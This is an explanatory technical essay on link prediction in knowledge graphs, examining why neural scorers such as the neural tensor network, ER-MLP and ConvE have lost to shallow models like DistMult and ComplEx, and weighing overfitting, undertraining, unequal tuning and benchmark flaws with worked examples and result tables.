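# Deep Neural Models and Shallow Baselines on Simple Relational Prediction: When the Deeper Model Loses, and Why

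## Scoring links in a graph, and three explanations for why deep models lose

Link prediction is the task of finding missing connections in a network of facts. A database might record that Leonard Nimoy played Spock, and that Spock is a character in *Star Trek*, but have no entry linking Nimoy to the film. The usual method assigns every person, film or place a list of numbers, and uses a formula to turn the numbers for a candidate fact into a score. Researchers have proposed many such formulas since the early 2010s. Some are plain products or distances. Others pass the numbers through the non-linear layers of a neural network, which lets them represent many more kinds of pattern. Despite this flexibility, the neural formulas have lost to simpler ones on several well-known tests, sometimes to a formula that fits on one line. The same has happened in related tasks such as recommending films.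 Researchers disagree about why, but part of the published gap came from training choices and from the tests themselves.

Link prediction is a kind of structured prediction, in which a model has to produce many connected outputs instead of one label. Marking the grammatical role of every word in a sentence is another example, because if one word is the verb, that changes the likely roles of its neighbours. These problems are difficult because the number of possible joint answers grows quickly with the number of outputs. Twenty words with ten possible labels each allow 10^20 labellings, and a model that accounts for how the labels fit together can't simply label each word separately.

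A knowledge graph, meaning a set of facts about entities and the relations between them, poses the same problem on a huge scale. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) represents every possible fact as one cell in a three-way table, with a 1 where the fact holds. For Freebase, a public knowledge graph that then had over 40 million entities and 35,000 types of relation, the table has more than 10^19 cells. The cells also depend on one another, since someone born in Boston is probably a US citizen. Markov random fields, an older family of statistical models, represent these dependencies directly. Embedding models instead assume that the cells are independent once every entity and relation has its list of numbers. The probability of the whole table is then a product of one factor per cell, so the model can score each candidate fact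 on its own.

This is why link prediction counts as a simple form of structured prediction. Facts still depend on each other through the numbers they share. Boston has the same list of numbers in every fact about it, so adjusting that list to fit one fact shifts the scores of others. After training, scoring a fact takes the same small amount of arithmetic however large the graph is.

### A product and a small neural network

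Each fact is a triple (h, r, t) of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Leonard Nimoy, starredIn, Star Trek). Each entity and relation has an embedding, a learned list of commonly 100 to 500 numbers. The scoring function takes the triple's three embeddings and returns one number, where higher means more plausible.

Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, proposed one of the simplest scoring functions, DistMult. It multiplies the three embeddings position by position and adds up the results:

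f(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + h_d r_d t_d

If the embeddings are h = (1, 2), r = (0.5, 1) and t = (2, 1), the first position gives 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, so the score is 3. Swapping head and tail gives 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, so the score is still 3. Because the order of multiplication never matters, DistMult always gives "Anna is the parent of Ben" and "Ben is the parent of Anna" the same score. Kadlec and colleagues (2017) use DistMult as their model in *Knowledge Base Completion*, but call this built-in symmetry "clearly unrealistic".

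Several other common shallow models are related to DistMult. RESCAL, which is older and more general, gives each relation a full matrix, so every number in the head's vector can interact with every number in the tail's. DistMult keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, which cuts a relation from 10,000 parameters to 100 when the vectors have length 100. ComplEx keeps DistMult's form but uses complex numbers so that swapping the head and tail can change the score. TransE instead treats a relation as a step from head to tail and scores a triple by how close h + r is to t.

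The neural alternative can be nearly as compact. ER-MLP, a multilayer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers), scores a triple as

f(h, r, t) = w · g(W[h; r; t])

Here [h; r; t] is the three embeddings laid end to end, W is a matrix of learned weights, g is a non-linear function applied to each entry, and w holds the weights of the final sum. With the numbers above, the input is (1, 2, 0.5, 1, 2, 1). Suppose W has two rows, one computing h₁ − t₁ and the other h₂ − t₂, and g replaces negative values with zero. The rows give −1 and 1, g turns these into 0 and 1, and with final weights of 1 and 2 the score is 2. If we swap head and tail, the hidden values are 1 and 0, and the score is 1. These toy weights ignore the relation, which a trained network would not do, but they show that the network can represent direction.

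DistMult combines embeddings in a way designed by hand, whereas ER-MLP learns how to combine them while learning the embeddings themselves. Ravishankar, Chandrahas and Talukdar (2017), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Networks for Learning Representations of Knowledge Graphs*, liked this because one architecture could then adapt to different graphs. They used 10 to 20 hidden units per dimension of an entity's embedding. On WN18, a benchmark drawn from the lexical database WordNet, the smaller setting adds about 300,000 parameters to the 4.1 million in the embeddings, an increase of only 7%. Most of the capacity for memorising facts is probably in the embeddings, which the shallow models also have.

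In this literature a model with one or two hidden layers counts as deep. In *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) present their convolutional scorer, ConvE, as a multi-layer model but say it is "still shallow" compared with computer vision networks. Sometimes the extra layers come before the scorer. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) describes CompGCN, a graph neural network that builds each entity's vector from its neighbours through several layers and then scores links with a simple bilinear formula; DistMult's formula works best.

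There was a decent practical argument for depth. A shallow model can become more expressive only through longer embeddings, which take more memory for every entity in the graph. Dettmers and colleagues estimate that DistMult with embeddings of length 200 would need 33 GB for all of Freebase. Extra layers also add features, but all entities share those layers, so the memory they need does not depend on the number of entities.

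### How models learn, and how researchers score them

A knowledge graph normally holds only true triples, and a model trained on nothing else can do well by predicting that every triple is true, so training needs negative examples. The standard method is to corrupt a true triple by replacing its head or tail with another entity, so that (Leonard Nimoy, starredIn, Star Trek) becomes (Leonard Nimoy, starredIn, Boston). Most corrupted triples are false because there are so many entities to draw from, but some are true. Nickel and colleagues note that 71% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth, so a triple's absence from the graph is weak evidence that it is false.

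The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Yang and colleagues used a margin loss, which for each pair of a true and a corrupted triple is

max(0, corrupted score − true score + 1)

With a margin of 1, if the true triple scores 3 and the corrupted one 2.5, the loss is 0.5. Once the corrupted score falls to 2, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect on training. Later work mostly switched to cross-entropy, which converts scores into probabilities and keeps pushing the true triple's probability up and the others' down. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* reports that two large benchmark studies found models trained with margin losses to be consistently the worst. Comparing an old shallow model trained with a margin loss to a newer deep one trained with cross-entropy therefore mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of depth.

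Researchers test a model by holding back some true triples and turning each into two questions, (h, r, ?) and (?, r, t). The model scores every entity as a possible answer, and researchers record the rank of the correct one. Many questions have several true answers, so researchers usually use filtered ranking, which removes the other known answers before computing the rank. Suppose the held-out answer to a question about Nimoy's films is *Star Trek*, and the model ranks it second, behind *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. If the graph already lists *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* as one of his films, filtering moves *Star Trek* up to rank 1.

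Filtered ranking also only lightly penalizes DistMult's symmetry, which gives a fact and its reversal the same score. The test compares each fact with wrong answers that differ from it in one entity, so it never compares a fact with its own reversal, where both entities change position. The flaw has little effect on starredIn, because the first entity is always a person and the second is always a film. It matters more for relations such as parenthood, where DistMult will give Anna's own mother a high score as a candidate for Anna's child.

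The two most common summaries of the ranks are mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of one divided by the rank, and Hits@10, which is the share of questions whose correct answer ranks in the top ten. For three questions with ranks 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.533 and Hits@10 is 100%. If the last answer falls to rank 11, Hits@10 drops to 67% but the MRR only drops to 0.530. If instead the second answer rises to rank 1, the MRR increases to 0.7 and Hits@10 stays at 100%. Which of two models scores higher can therefore depend on the metric.

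Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, trained seven models five times each with different random seeds. On WN18RR, a repaired version of WN18, ConvE averaged an MRR of 0.410 against DistMult's 0.422. On FB15k-237, a benchmark taken from Freebase, ConvE led by 0.324 to 0.312. The standard deviations across seeds were between 0.001 and 0.003, so a gap of 0.012 is small but too large to attribute to the seed. Predictions can still change a lot between runs when MRR is stable. Two runs of RotatE, another shallow model, shared on average only 4.3 of their top ten answers on FB15k-237.

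### What each explanation predicts

Ravishankar and colleagues compared ER-MLP, a neural model, with ComplEx on the same two graphs. On FB15k-237, which has 14,541 entities and 237 relations, ER-MLP had the higher MRR, 0.342 against 0.326. On WN18RR, which has 40,943 entities but only 11 relations, it had the lower, 0.366 against 0.444. Following a suggestion by Dettmers and colleagues, they attributed the WN18RR result to linear models being "easier to optimize". Yang and colleagues had earlier seen poor results from the neural tensor network, a scorer with far more parameters per relation, and wrote that this "suggests overfitting". The first explanation would mean that the deep model underfits its training data, and the second that it overfits. Both groups were reasoning from test scores, which can't distinguish underfitting from overfitting.

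**Training difficulty** means that good parameter values exist but the optimiser fails to find them, so it predicts high error on the training data itself. The classic demonstration is *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on the ImageNet photo collection. The deeper network had a higher error rate on held-out images (28.54% against 27.94%) and higher training error throughout. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that the higher training error is the odder result, because more parameters might well hurt on new data but ought to make the training data easier to fit. He and colleagues then added shortcut connections, which carry a block's input past its layers and add it to the output. These added no parameters, yet the 34-layer network's held-out error fell to 25.03%, while the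 18-layer network's hardly changed. Training difficulty therefore also predicts that a version of the same network that is easier to optimise should recover the lost accuracy.

The ImageNet result involved 34 layers, whereas these models have one or two, so it is not evidence that a single hidden layer is hard to train. Training error can also mislead. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent memorisation, raises training error by design, and Ravishankar and colleagues applied it to half of the hidden units. A fair check would switch off the regularisation and rank the training triples in the same way as the test triples. Ranks are better than losses for this check because a margin loss of 0.2 is not comparable to a cross-entropy of 0.2.

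If **overfitting** is the explanation, we should see the reverse pattern, with low training error and high test error, and the gap between deep and shallow models should shrink with stronger regularisation or more data. Nickel and colleagues report that the neural tensor network tends to overfit, "at least" on the relatively small datasets of two earlier studies, a qualification that fits the prediction about data. Dettmers and colleagues found that removing ConvE's hidden-layer dropout hurt performance more than any other removal they tried, which shows that the model needs regularisation but not that overfitting explains any particular defeat.

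The remaining explanation, **unneeded expressiveness**, is that the deep model can represent patterns the task doesn't contain. By itself, this predicts a tie rather than a loss. He and colleagues give the argument for stacked layers. A deeper network can compute exactly the same function as a trained shallow one if it copies the shallow network's layers and each added layer passes its input through unchanged. If the deep model still loses, either training failed to reach a solution that good (training difficulty), or it reached one that fits the training data equally well but generalizes worse (overfitting). Surplus expressiveness may make either more likely, but it causes a loss only through one of them.

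The argument works only when the deep model contains the shallow one. The neural tensor network does contain the bilinear models, as Yang and colleagues note. ER-MLP fits the argument less well because it applies a nonlinear function to weighted sums of its inputs. It can therefore only approximate a product of two inputs, and a close approximation may take many hidden units. Calling such a model "more expressive" is imprecise, and it may lose partly because it must learn a function that the shallow model computes directly.

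All three explanations assume that the reported gap reflects a real difference between the models, and there are two reasons to doubt that. The first is that the models may have been tuned unequally. Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020), in *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!*, searched the same wide range of losses, optimisers and other settings for five models. With its formula unchanged, DistMult reached an MRR of 0.343 on FB15k-237, up from the first published figure of 0.241. That gain is more than eight times the 0.012 gap between ConvE and DistMult in the seed experiment. If unequal tuning causes a gap, the gap should shrink or change sign once both models get an equal search. Unequal tuning is hard to separate from training difficulty, though. Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, found that ConvE's results on WN18RR varied widely with the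 training set-up. A model that works well only under a few settings is hard to train in practice, even if the optimiser works well once those settings are found.

The other reason is faulty measurement. Ravishankar and colleagues report that 72% of the test triples in the original WN18 are reversals of facts in the training data, so a high score there may reflect little more than skill at reversing. Tied scores can also inflate results. If a model gives the correct answer and a thousand wrong ones the same score, an evaluation program that breaks ties in the model's favour will rank the correct answer first. Ali and colleagues found that one model, SimplE, scored almost zero on two benchmarks when they counted ties realistically and much higher when they counted them optimistically. If a gap between two models comes from measurement, fixing the test should remove it without any change to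 either model.

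## The neural tensor network against bilinear models

The neural tensor network (NTN) was the first neural scorer to lose clearly to simpler formulas in a side-by-side test. *Reasoning With Neural Tensor Networks for Knowledge Base Completion* (Socher, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reported that it beat four simpler models. A year later, Yang and colleagues trained it alongside four simpler models of their own choosing, and it came last on almost every measure. Most later papers attribute this to the NTN having too many parameters and overfitting. That may be partly right, but nobody published the training errors that would settle it, and a 2018 rerun suggests that the NTN was also undertrained.

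### What the network computes

The NTN scores a triple as

f(h, r, t) = u · tanh(hᵀWt + V[h; t] + b)

Each relation r has its own weights u, W, V and b, and so its own small network. W is a stack of k square matrices called slices. Each slice multiplies every number in the head's vector by every number in the tail's and takes a weighted sum of the products, as RESCAL does with its single matrix. V is an ordinary network layer, which takes weighted sums of the two vectors but never multiplies one by the other, and b is a constant. Together these give k numbers. Tanh maps each of them into the range from −1 to 1, and u weights them into the final score.

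Suppose h = (1, 2), t = (2, 1), and the network has a single slice with 0.5 and 1 on its diagonal, plus a weight of 0.5 linking the head's first number to the tail's second. The diagonal gives 0.5 × 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 × 1 = 3, as in DistMult, and the extra weight adds 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. If V subtracts the head's second number and b is −1, the sum is 3.5 − 2 − 1 = 0.5. Since tanh(0.5) is 0.46, a final weight of 2 gives a score of 0.92. With head and tail swapped, the sum is 3 and the score is 1.99, so the network can represent direction. Because tanh flattens large values, doubling that sum from 3 to 6 would only raise the score from 1.99 to 2.00.

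The formula reduces to RESCAL's with one slice and no V, b or tanh. Socher and colleagues wanted several slices so that each could handle a different kind of entity pair. For the relation "has part", one slice might deal with animals and another with cars. They expected the added expressive power to be useful "especially for larger databases".

The paper also changed how the model represents entities, making each entity's vector the average of the vectors for the words in its name. A fact about the Bengal tiger therefore also taught the model something about the Sumatran tiger. The word vectors started from values learned on large text collections.

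The test was triple classification, in which the model decides whether a given triple is true. Half of the test triples were real and half were corrupted, and the model answered "true" if the score passed a threshold chosen separately for each relation. The NTN got 86.2% right on a WordNet graph and 90.0% on a Freebase graph, against 84.1% and 87.7% for the full bilinear model. A network with V but no slices got 76.0% and 85.3%. Starting the word vectors from random values, rather than from vectors trained on outside text, lowered the NTN's accuracy by 1.5 points on WordNet and 1.1 on Freebase, drops equal to a good part of its lead over the bilinear model.

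In the NeurIPS reviews of *Reasoning With Neural Tensor Networks for Knowledge Base Completion*, one reviewer pointed out that the bilinear model beat the NTN on WordNet when each entity had its own vector instead of an average of word vectors. Another thought the NTN did worse there probably because it overfit, and guessed that "a simpler model will probably work better in most situations". This reviewer wanted to see a ranking test and results for relations with few training examples. The authors replied that their results showed no overfitting problem and that they could use fewer tensor slices for relations with less data.

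### Five models, one set-up

Yang and colleagues ran the ranking test on WN18 and FB15k, the older and larger version of FB15k-237. All five of their models used entity vectors of length 100, the same margin loss with two corrupted triples for each true one, and the same penalty on large relation weights. They were trained with AdaGrad, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The parameter counts below follow from the formulas.

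| Model | Parameters per relation | FB15k MRR | FB15k Hits@10 | WN18 MRR | WN18 Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTN, 4 slices | about 40,800 | 0.25 | 41.4% | 0.53 | 66.1% |
| Bilinear plus linear term | about 10,200 | 0.30 | 49.0% | 0.87 | 91.6% |
| Full bilinear | 10,000 | 0.31 | 51.9% | 0.89 | 92.8% |
| TransE | 100 | 0.32 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 90.9% |
| DistMult | 100 | 0.35 | 57.7% | 0.83 | 94.2% |

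On FB15k, the simpler the model, the higher it ranks, with DistMult ahead of TransE at equal size. This order doesn't hold on WN18, where the full bilinear model has the best MRR and TransE, one of the two smallest models, has the worst. The model in the second row of the table has one slice instead of the NTN's four and no tanh, so the increase from 0.53 to 0.87 on WN18 could come from either change.

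On WN18, TransE usually ranks the correct entity in the top ten but seldom first. Its Hits@10 is nearly as good as any other model's, but *Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reports that it ranked the correct entity first in only 11.5% of cases. The pattern persisted after retraining. *A survey of embedding models of entities and relationships* (2017) lists a later TransE run with a Hits@10 of 94.3% and an MRR of 0.495.

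A likely reason is the geometry of TransE, which is trained to place h + r near t. For a symmetric relation such as "similar to", t + r must also be near h, and both can hold only if r is close to zero. But then the entity closest to h + r is h itself, so the model ranks h above the true answer, and the best possible reciprocal rank is 0.5. Relations with many correct tails cause a related problem, because those tails must all lie near a single point, where wrong entities can easily end up among them. So having few parameters isn't enough to do well, since DistMult has exactly as many as TransE and differs in multiplying the vectors instead of adding them.

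### Did the NTN overfit?

The first argument for overfitting is the NTN's parameter count. For each relation, four slices of 100 × 100 weights make 40,000 parameters, V adds 4 × 200 = 800, and u and b add four each, for a total of 40,808. FB15k has 1,345 relations, so the NTN has about 54.9 million relation parameters, compared with 134,500 for DistMult. Both models also have 1.5 million parameters for the entity vectors. The training set has 483,142 triples, or about 360 per relation on average. The NTN therefore has over a hundred relation weights for every training triple, which makes memorisation look likely.

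The results on the two graphs in Yang and colleagues' table don't fit this account very well, though. WN18 has only 18 relations, with nearly 7,900 training triples for each. The NTN has about 735,000 relation weights there, far fewer than the 4.1 million numbers in the entity vectors. If surplus relation weights were the main problem, the NTN should have trailed the full bilinear model by less on WN18 than on FB15k. Instead it trailed by 0.36 in MRR on WN18 and by 0.06 on FB15k.

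Yang and colleagues also tested a version of FB15k restricted to the 401 relations with at least 100 training examples. DistMult's lead over the NTN was 0.12 on this version and 0.10 on the full graph. If the NTN did worse because it overfit sparse relations, one would expect the lead to shrink when they were removed. This is only weak evidence against overfitting, though, because the removed relations accounted for about 5% of the triples.

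The NTN's accuracy on its own training triples would be the most helpful evidence, but Yang and colleagues didn't report it. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013), which introduced TransE, reports such a check for Structured Embeddings, an older model that gives each relation two full matrices. Structured Embeddings can reproduce anything TransE does if its vectors are one number longer, yet on 50,000 training triples its Hits@10 was 35.5%, against TransE's 42.7%. The more expressive model did worse even on data it had already seen, which indicates underfitting rather than overfitting. This result doesn't carry over directly to the NTN, which Bordes and colleagues had no chance to test, because Structured Embeddings has no hidden layer. But it shows that a scorer with many weights per relation can lose because it is hard to train.

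### Did the shared settings favour small models?

Some of the shared settings were the same ones Socher and colleagues had used for the NTN: vectors of length 100, four slices and a weight penalty of 0.0001. But they had chosen these for graphs with more than 10,000 training triples per relation, and there is no particular reason to think the same penalty and number of slices would suit FB15k, which has 360. A separate search for settings for each model might well have picked a smaller or more heavily penalised NTN.

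The optimiser is another concern. Socher and colleagues trained the NTN with L-BFGS, which uses an estimate of the loss's curvature as well as its gradient, because AdaGrad had done slightly worse. Yang and colleagues got a Hits@10 of 53.9% from TransE on FB15k, up from the 47.1% that Bordes and colleagues had reported, and attributed the difference mainly to using AdaGrad. This 6.8-point gain is larger than DistMult's 3.8-point lead over TransE in Yang and colleagues' results.

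Leaving out the word vectors probably did the NTN no harm on Freebase. Yang and colleagues tested a variant of DistMult that applies tanh to the entity vectors, and its MRR on the 401-relation graph fell from 0.39 to 0.28 when they built those vectors from word vectors. They suspected that the words in a name carry little information about the person, place or film it belongs to. On WordNet, where entities are ordinary words and phrases, Socher and colleagues had found that word vectors consistently helped, so leaving them out may have hurt the NTN there.

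The most informative evidence came four years later, when Ishihara, Hayashi and colleagues (2018) reran the NTN on the same two graphs in *Neural Tensor Networks with Diagonal Slice Matrices*. They used the same vector length, number of slices, penalty, optimiser, starting step size and number of passes through the data. The main recorded difference was the batch size, the number of triples the optimiser processes before each weight update. Yang and colleagues had set "the number of mini-batches to 10". If that means ten per pass, their NTN received 1,000 updates on FB15k and 3,000 on WN18. Ishihara and colleagues used batches of 1,000 triples, which gives about 48,000 updates on FB15k and 42,000 on WN18.

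The NTN's MRR rose from 0.25 to 0.380 on FB15k and from 0.53 to 0.754 on WN18. Extra training normally makes overfitting worse, so a gain of this size suggests that the original NTN was undertrained. Yang and colleagues reported that they stopped training once every model's performance had levelled off, but a learning curve can also flatten because the optimiser is making very slow progress. The two implementations may differ in ways that neither paper records, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the batch size.

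The rerun NTN scores 0.380, above DistMult's 0.35 in the 2014 table, but the comparison isn't fair because DistMult didn't get the extra updates. Ishihara and colleagues didn't retrain DistMult, and instead quote figures for it from another paper, 0.654 on FB15k and 0.822 on WN18.

### Fewer weights, different results

Ishihara and colleagues accepted the overfitting explanation and built smaller versions of the NTN to reduce overfitting. One version keeps only the diagonal of each slice, so each slice computes a DistMult score. This is justified mathematically if all the slices share the same principal axes, because each can then be written as W = ODOᵀ, where O is a rotation common to all of them and D is diagonal. Then hᵀWt equals (Oᵀh)ᵀD(Oᵀt), and the entity vectors can absorb the rotation. Another version extends the diagonal one to complex values, as ComplEx extends DistMult. They also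 tried an older method that replaces each slice with a low-rank product of two thin matrices. All versions keep the tanh layer. The parameter counts below follow from their formulas and leave out the final weights u.

| Version | Parameters per relation | FB15k MRR | WN18 MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slices (V and b only) | 804 | 0.259 | 0.111 |
| 4 diagonal slices | 1,204 | 0.443 | 0.824 |
| 4 slices of rank 1 | 1,604 | 0.278 | 0.243 |
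| 4 complex diagonal slices | 2,404 | 0.490 | 0.857 |
| 1 full slice | 10,201 | 0.347 | 0.740 |
| 4 slices of rank 25 | 20,804 | 0.341 | 0.618 |
| 4 full slices (the NTN) | 40,804 | 0.380 | 0.754 |

Ishihara and colleagues concluded that diagonal slices solve the overfitting problem, but only the diagonal rows fit that explanation. Going from one full slice to four quadruples the relation weights and improves the result on both graphs. Cutting the slices down to rank 1 removes about 96% of the weights and makes the result far worse. The low-rank version may do badly because a product of two learned matrices can be harder to optimise than one, but the number of weights is still clearly a poor guide to accuracy here. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the model multiplies matching positions of the two vectors, as DistMult and ComplEx do. The version with no multiplication at all is the worst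 on both graphs.

The table also makes tanh an unlikely cause of the network's weaker results. With four diagonal slices and tanh, the network scored 0.824 on WN18, practically the same as the quoted 0.822 for plain DistMult. The non-linear layer neither visibly helped nor hurt there, as expected if the extra expressiveness was not needed. On FB15k the same network scored far below the quoted DistMult figure, 0.443 against 0.654, but the models came from different training set-ups, so the gap could have several causes.

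The NTN's defeat probably had more than one cause. Too few training updates explain much of the low 2014 scores. Full slices still do worse than diagonal ones under equal training, which could be due to overfitting or to the difficulty of finding a good solution among so many weights. Nobody has published the training ranks that would distinguish these explanations, but the overfitting explanation has persisted. Nickel and colleagues gave it in 2015, citing Yang and colleagues' comparison and an earlier one in which ER-MLP narrowly beat the NTN. *NePTuNe* (2021), which proposes a neural scorer whose relations share parameters, still attributes overfitting in the NTN to its separate weights for each relation.

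### The 2017 rematch

ER-MLP avoids the NTN's parameter problem because all relations share its hidden layer. With vectors of length 100, each new relation adds 100 parameters, the same as in DistMult. If neural scorers performed worse only because they had too many relation-specific weights, ER-MLP should have been competitive with DistMult.

Ravishankar and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a more modern training recipe that used cross-entropy, dropout and Adam, a newer optimiser. They chose the vector length, hidden layer size, batch size and weight penalty on held-out data. They also retrained ComplEx and compared the two models on FB15k-237, WN18RR and four other graphs. The four included FB13 and WN11, which Socher and colleagues had built for the NTN and which this study used for ranking.

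| Graph | ER-MLP MRR | ComplEx MRR | ER-MLP Hits@10 | ComplEx Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB13 | 0.479 | 0.382 | 63.1% | 51.4% |
| FB15k-237 | 0.342 | 0.326 | 54.0% | 50.7% |
| WN11 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 14.0% | 10.9% |
| WN18 | 0.895 | 0.938 | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| WN18RR | 0.366 | 0.444 | 41.9% | 50.7% |
| FB15k | 0.570 | 0.750 | 80.1% | 87.3% |

The neural model won clearly on FB13 and narrowly on FB15k-237. It tied on WN11 by MRR, though both models did so badly there that the tie means little, and it lost on the other three. Its largest loss was on FB15k. The number of relation weights can't explain that loss, because ER-MLP has so few. It may be partly because 54% of FB15k's test triples are reversals of training facts. ComplEx can represent a reversed relation exactly by flipping a sign in the relation's vector, while ER-MLP has to learn an approximation. WN18RR has no such reversals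 by the authors' count, so the loss there needs another explanation. The one they took from Dettmers and colleagues depends on how many links of one type point at an entity.

Retraining ComplEx greatly reduced ER-MLP's lead on FB15k-237. *TuckER* (2019) lists an earlier published MRR of 0.247 for ComplEx on that graph, which would have put ER-MLP ahead by 0.095. Against the retrained ComplEx, ER-MLP led by 0.016. On WN18RR, the published and retrained ComplEx scores are nearly identical, at 0.440 and 0.444, so ER-MLP loses to both.

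All of these results are now dated. The retuned DistMult of Ruffinelli and colleagues has since matched ER-MLP on FB15k-237, and Ali and colleagues have tested both ER-MLP and the NTN in a benchmark of 21 models.

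## ConvE against DistMult on sparse and dense graphs

Ravishankar and colleagues borrowed their explanation for ER-MLP's loss on WN18RR from Dettmers and colleagues, whose own model, ConvE, beat DistMult easily on some graphs and barely on others. Dettmers and colleagues proposed that deep models do well where many links of one type point at the same entity, and they tested this by deleting entities from two graphs to see whether the winner changed. It did on the thinned-out Freebase graph, where DistMult won by a wide margin. But they left a lot about the experiment unreported, and most later comparisons of the two models don't fit the pattern.

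### How ConvE scores a triple

Convolution comes from image recognition, where a small block of weights (a filter) slides over a grid of pixels and computes a weighted sum at each position. An embedding is a list of numbers, so ConvE must first reshape it into a grid.

ConvE's code page, *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings resources*, gives the default sizes. Each embedding has 200 numbers. ConvE folds the head's vector into 20 rows of 10, does the same with the relation's vector, and stacks the two into a grid of 40 rows. It then slides 32 filters of 3 × 3 weights over the grid. Each filter fits in 38 × 8 positions, so the filters produce 9,728 numbers, and ConvE replaces the negative ones with zero. A dense layer, in which every input feeds every output, turns these numbers back into a vector of length 200, and negative values again become zero. The score of each candidate tail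 is the inner product of this vector with the tail's embedding, which is the sum of the products of matching entries.

In a small example, the head is (3, 1, 2, 1) and the relation is (0, 1, 1, 1). Folded and stacked, they form a grid with rows (3, 1), (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The only filter is 2 × 2 and subtracts the bottom-right number it covers from the top-left one. It gives 3 − 1 = 2 at the top, 2 − 1 = 1 in the middle and 0 − 1 = −1 at the bottom, which becomes 0. If the dense layer turns (2, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 2, 1), a tail (2, 1, 1, 0) scores 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 4 and a tail (0, 3, 0, 1) scores 1.

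Only the middle position in this example covers numbers from both the head and the relation. At full size, 16 of the 304 positions do. Dettmers and colleagues chose grids because two stacked grids touch along a whole row, while two lists laid end to end touch at a single point. They found that one-dimensional convolution did consistently worse. Most of the mixing between head and relation must still happen in the dense layer, which has about 1.9 million weights, compared with 288 in the filters.

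DistMult also takes an inner product with each tail, using the position-by-position product of the head and relation vectors. ConvE replaces only this position-by-position product with a network, so its extra layers change how the head and relation combine but not how the tail enters the score. ConvE is fast because the network has to run only once per question. Scoring all the tails together cut an evaluation on FB15k from 3.34 hours to 35 seconds.

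### Two hypotheses about the graph

The property Dettmers and colleagues had in mind is relation-specific indegree, the number of links of one relation that point at the same entity. Suppose a graph records that four people were born in Boston and that two films are set there. Six links point at Boston, but its relation-specific indegree is 4 for "born in" and 2 for "set in". Their example is the United States, which has an indegree of over 10,000 for "was born in".

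They argued that those 10,000 people include actors, politicians and academics who have little else in common, and that a model with several layers of features can capture the differences better. The formulas partly support this. Once the relation and tail are fixed, DistMult's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the head's embedding, so it can only separate the US-born from everyone else with a flat boundary, while ConvE can use a curved one. But the people's embeddings are learned too, and training can often move them to the right side of a flat boundary. That should become difficult only when the same people appear in many other facts that pull their embeddings elsewhere.

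The second hypothesis is that deeper models are harder to optimise, so a shallow model "might suffice" on graphs with low relation-specific indegree, such as WN18 and WN18RR. This implies only that DistMult should match ConvE on such graphs, but the experiment tested the stronger claim that DistMult does better.

### Deleting entities

Relation-specific indegree is high in FB15k (dense) and low in WN18 (sparse). Dettmers and colleagues made a sparse version of FB15k by deleting high-indegree entities and a dense version of WN18 by deleting low-indegree ones. The table compares their results on these versions with the scores they list for the full graphs.

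| Graph | ConvE Hits@10 | DistMult Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k, full | 0.873 | 0.824 |
| FB15k, made sparse | 0.586 | 0.728 |
| WN18, full | 0.955 | 0.936 |
| WN18, made dense | 0.952 | 0.938 |

They concluded that both hypotheses hold. The Freebase result fits, because ConvE's lead of 0.049 became a deficit of 0.142. The WordNet result fits much less well. ConvE was already ahead on the full WN18, where DistMult should have had the advantage, and making the graph denser shrank ConvE's lead slightly instead of widening it.

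Still, changing the data is a better test than comparing results across datasets. FB15k and WN18 differ in subject matter, size and number of relations, any of which could decide which model wins. Comparing a graph with a thinned version of itself removes some of those differences.

Deleting entities to change a graph's indegree also changes the graph in other ways. Every fact about a deleted entity is lost, so the sparse FB15k must have had fewer training facts, perhaps far fewer. The share of reversed facts may have changed as well. Some test entities may have lost all their training facts, a problem that already affects WN18RR, where 212 entities in the test set never appear in training. Dettmers and colleagues don't give the sizes of the altered graphs or the cut-off for high or low indegree. They also don't report repeated runs for this test, though they did average ten runs on a small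 benchmark where results varied a lot.

The tuning was also unequal. They searched over ConvE's dropout rates, vector length, batch size and learning rate, while the DistMult models they trained themselves had vectors of length 100 and the weaker margin loss. That should have hurt DistMult, which makes its win on the sparse FB15k more impressive. But ConvE may have had the wrong settings for that graph. Dettmers and colleagues had raised the dropout on ConvE's hidden layer from 0.3 to 0.5 on the same small benchmark, and they don't mention doing so here. A model with 1.9 million shared weights could easily overfit if it was tuned on a large graph and then trained on a reduced version of it.

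So the result can't support the claim that ConvE lost because it was hard to optimise. Dettmers and colleagues didn't report ConvE's error on the training facts, which would help distinguish that explanation from overfitting.

### The PageRank analysis

Dettmers and colleagues also looked for the pattern across whole benchmarks using PageRank, which rates an entity by the links pointing to it and gives more weight to links from well-linked entities. They compared the mean PageRank of the entities in each test set with the reduction in error from DistMult to ConvE, and reported a correlation of 0.83 over eight datasets.

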